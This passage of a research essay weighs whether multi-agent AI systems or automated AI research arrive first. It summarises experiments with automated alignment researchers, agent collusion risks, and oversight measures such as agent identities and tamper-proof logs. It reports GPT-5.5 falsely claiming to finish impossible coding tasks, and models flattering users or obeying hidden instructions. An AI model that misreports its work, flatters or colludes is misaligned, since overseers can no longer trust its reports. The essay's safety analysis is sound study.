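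*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar result for work in business software. Adding a separate planning agent helped weaker models modestly, but a single agent remained competitive and was consistently more cost-efficient. The paper suggests that the extra agent mainly makes up for the underlying model's limits on complex tasks.

These tasks are much shorter than a research project, and the Gemini model is now old. But the results make it less likely that groups of agents will be indispensable once a single model is nearly good enough. Companies may still use groups, since they can run thousands of copies of one excellent model.

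Ruthenis doubts that either approach will be enough. He thinks having agents check each other's work doesn't reliably stop them from relying on templates from their training. He expects AI companies to build vast organisations of agents, structured roughly like a research industry, that will stall before they can keep improving AI by themselves. He puts the chance at roughly 80% that language models either can't automate research on language models or reach a disappointing end point when they do.

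He does allow that models lacking a basic ability might still automate the research that improves them. Much research on language models has a checkable result, such as a lower loss or a higher benchmark score, so a company could discard failed attempts and keep trying until something works. If research is automated this way, he expects safety research to fall behind, because human values can't be checked as a loss or a score can.

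The mathematical results of 2026 are awkward for his view but don't refute it, because he has argued that models could automate formal mathematics without new ideas, since they can draw on far more known results than any person. AI research would be a better test, and the agents that abandoned their best directions in the July 2026 study behaved much as he would predict.

### Four cases

The order depends on whether returns slow and whether a single agent could eventually do all the work of a superhuman AI researcher, both of which are uncertain. The table counts many agents as "needed" only if a single agent could never do all of that work.

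| | One model is enough | One model is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Returns don't slow | Automated research comes first, and soon | Automated research and the need for groups arrive together |
| Returns slow | Groups may be indispensable for a while | They arrive together, but late or never |

If returns don't slow and one model is enough, a single agent will soon be able to do AI research. That leaves little time in which a group of agents could do something important that no single agent can. Companies would still run many copies, but only to save time.

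Slower returns would lengthen the time a single agent takes to catch up with a group. Suppose a group can already do what a single agent will be able to do after one more doubling of its time horizon. The single agent would catch up in 3.6 months if its horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but would need a year if each doubling takes 12 months. During that year, the premise that some useful work needs a group is true. If that work includes all of AI research, however, then automated research has also arrived, with the group as the automated researcher.

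A single agent might not be enough to automate AI research, even if models improve quickly. A research programme might involve too many connected details for one agent's working memory, or it might need reviewers who haven't seen the author's reasoning. In that case, research can't be automated until people learn to organise groups of agents well. That could take longer than improving the models, or the models might learn to organise themselves.

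If returns are also slow, a group of agents has to make up for its members being weaker, and automated research comes late. If Ruthenis is right that the models lack something basic, no number of them will be enough, and automating research will require a different kind of AI. His argument doesn't depend on slowing returns, because he expects benchmark scores to keep rising anyway.

The original conclusion was that people will face the problems of multi-agent systems for a long time without help from automated researchers. This fits best if a single model isn't enough to automate AI research. It also requires groups of agents that are useful enough for companies to deploy widely but not good enough at research to automate it. That combination is plausible, since a business can use agents that follow instructions reliably even if they have poor research judgment.

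### Whether the choice is a false one

One objection to the question is that the two are the same thing, because many agents already do the automated research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an August 2026 experiment in Anthropic's fellowship programme that used a group of agents. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel to correct one fault in a small model, such as its tendency to flatter users. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and posted the result and the code on a shared forum. A separate program scored the results.

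With the forum, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement on flattery, compared with 17.1% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. Removing the literature survey lowered the result by more, from 29.4% to 20.7%, also in single runs.

The objection is right about how companies automate research now, and probably about how they will in the future. If the first automated researchers are groups of agents, people can't postpone every multi-agent problem until after those groups arrive. But the objection doesn't show that a group is necessary, since one agent given five times as long might have found equally good methods.

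The two kinds of group also carry different risks. In the experiment, all five agents that proposed methods were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and the same researchers controlled their tools, their budget and the forum. In the network that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the agents belong to many owners with conflicting interests, and nobody has full records of what they do. Collusion and unclear responsibility are much harder to deal with in such a network. An AI company could therefore automate research with the first kind of group before a large network of the second kind exists, especially if the wider economy adopts agents slowly.

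### Whether multi-agent safety work can wait

If automated researchers arrive first, people might leave multi-agent safety to them. The August experiment is the best evidence for doing so. The researchers also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours on the same problems. The participants proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human.

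Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Each automated score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The corrections may also have harmed the small models, which got worse at following instructions in all ten cases. The check for lost abilities would miss a drop of up to about 11 points.

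In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This test is closer to what people would want from automated safety research, where a model has to help align its successor.

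However, all ten faults are ones an individual model can have on its own. They include deception, invented facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document, but not collusion or coordination failures between agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has nothing to optimise without a benchmark, so someone has to define collusion and build a test for it before automated researchers of this kind can reduce it.

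*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), argues more generally that automated safety research could mislead people even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong. If people train agents by rewarding work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

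Combining the results is one of these tasks. Suppose ten studies each find that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten also rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory is wrong in a way that hides the danger. The chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Agents that share weights and training are especially likely to make such errors together, and they can produce far more studies than people can check.

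In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes like this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument is mostly theoretical, though they report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. People caught those false claims, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors go unnoticed.

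The experiment and the argument are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose faults that have benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks without them. People also set the experiment's targets and interpreted the evidence, which places it in what Bowkis and colleagues call an early stage of automation. They are more worried about a later stage, in which agents invent the measures and assemble the safety assessment themselves.

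Some questions in multi-agent safety are easier to test than others. A simulated market can show whether agents fix prices, and automated researchers could try thousands of ways to prevent it. Failures in small groups are also easy to observe, which gives researchers some of the feedback they lack for a single very powerful system. It is much harder to tell whether a result from a hundred agents holds for a million with different owners. Tomašev and colleagues warn that harmful group behaviour may not be predictable from the members' known properties.

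Some of this work has to come before automated researchers can be useful. They will probably work in groups, so people need to know how errors spread among copies of one model before relying on their safety findings. Other work requires agreement among companies and governments, which faster research may not speed up much. Tomašev and colleagues propose identities that link each agent to a legal owner, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatic brakes that slow a market when activity rises abnormally. These measures are easier to introduce before a large network of agents exists.

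Waiting makes more sense for work that a program can score, but only if automated researchers arrive soon. Suppose a project would take people two years and an automated researcher one month. If that researcher arrives in 18 months, waiting gets the project done five months sooner than having people start now. If it arrives in five years, waiting delays the project by more than three years. People who expect returns to slow therefore have more reason than others to begin now. Building a benchmark for collusion would be worthwhile on either timeline, because automated researchers could start using it as soon as they arrived.
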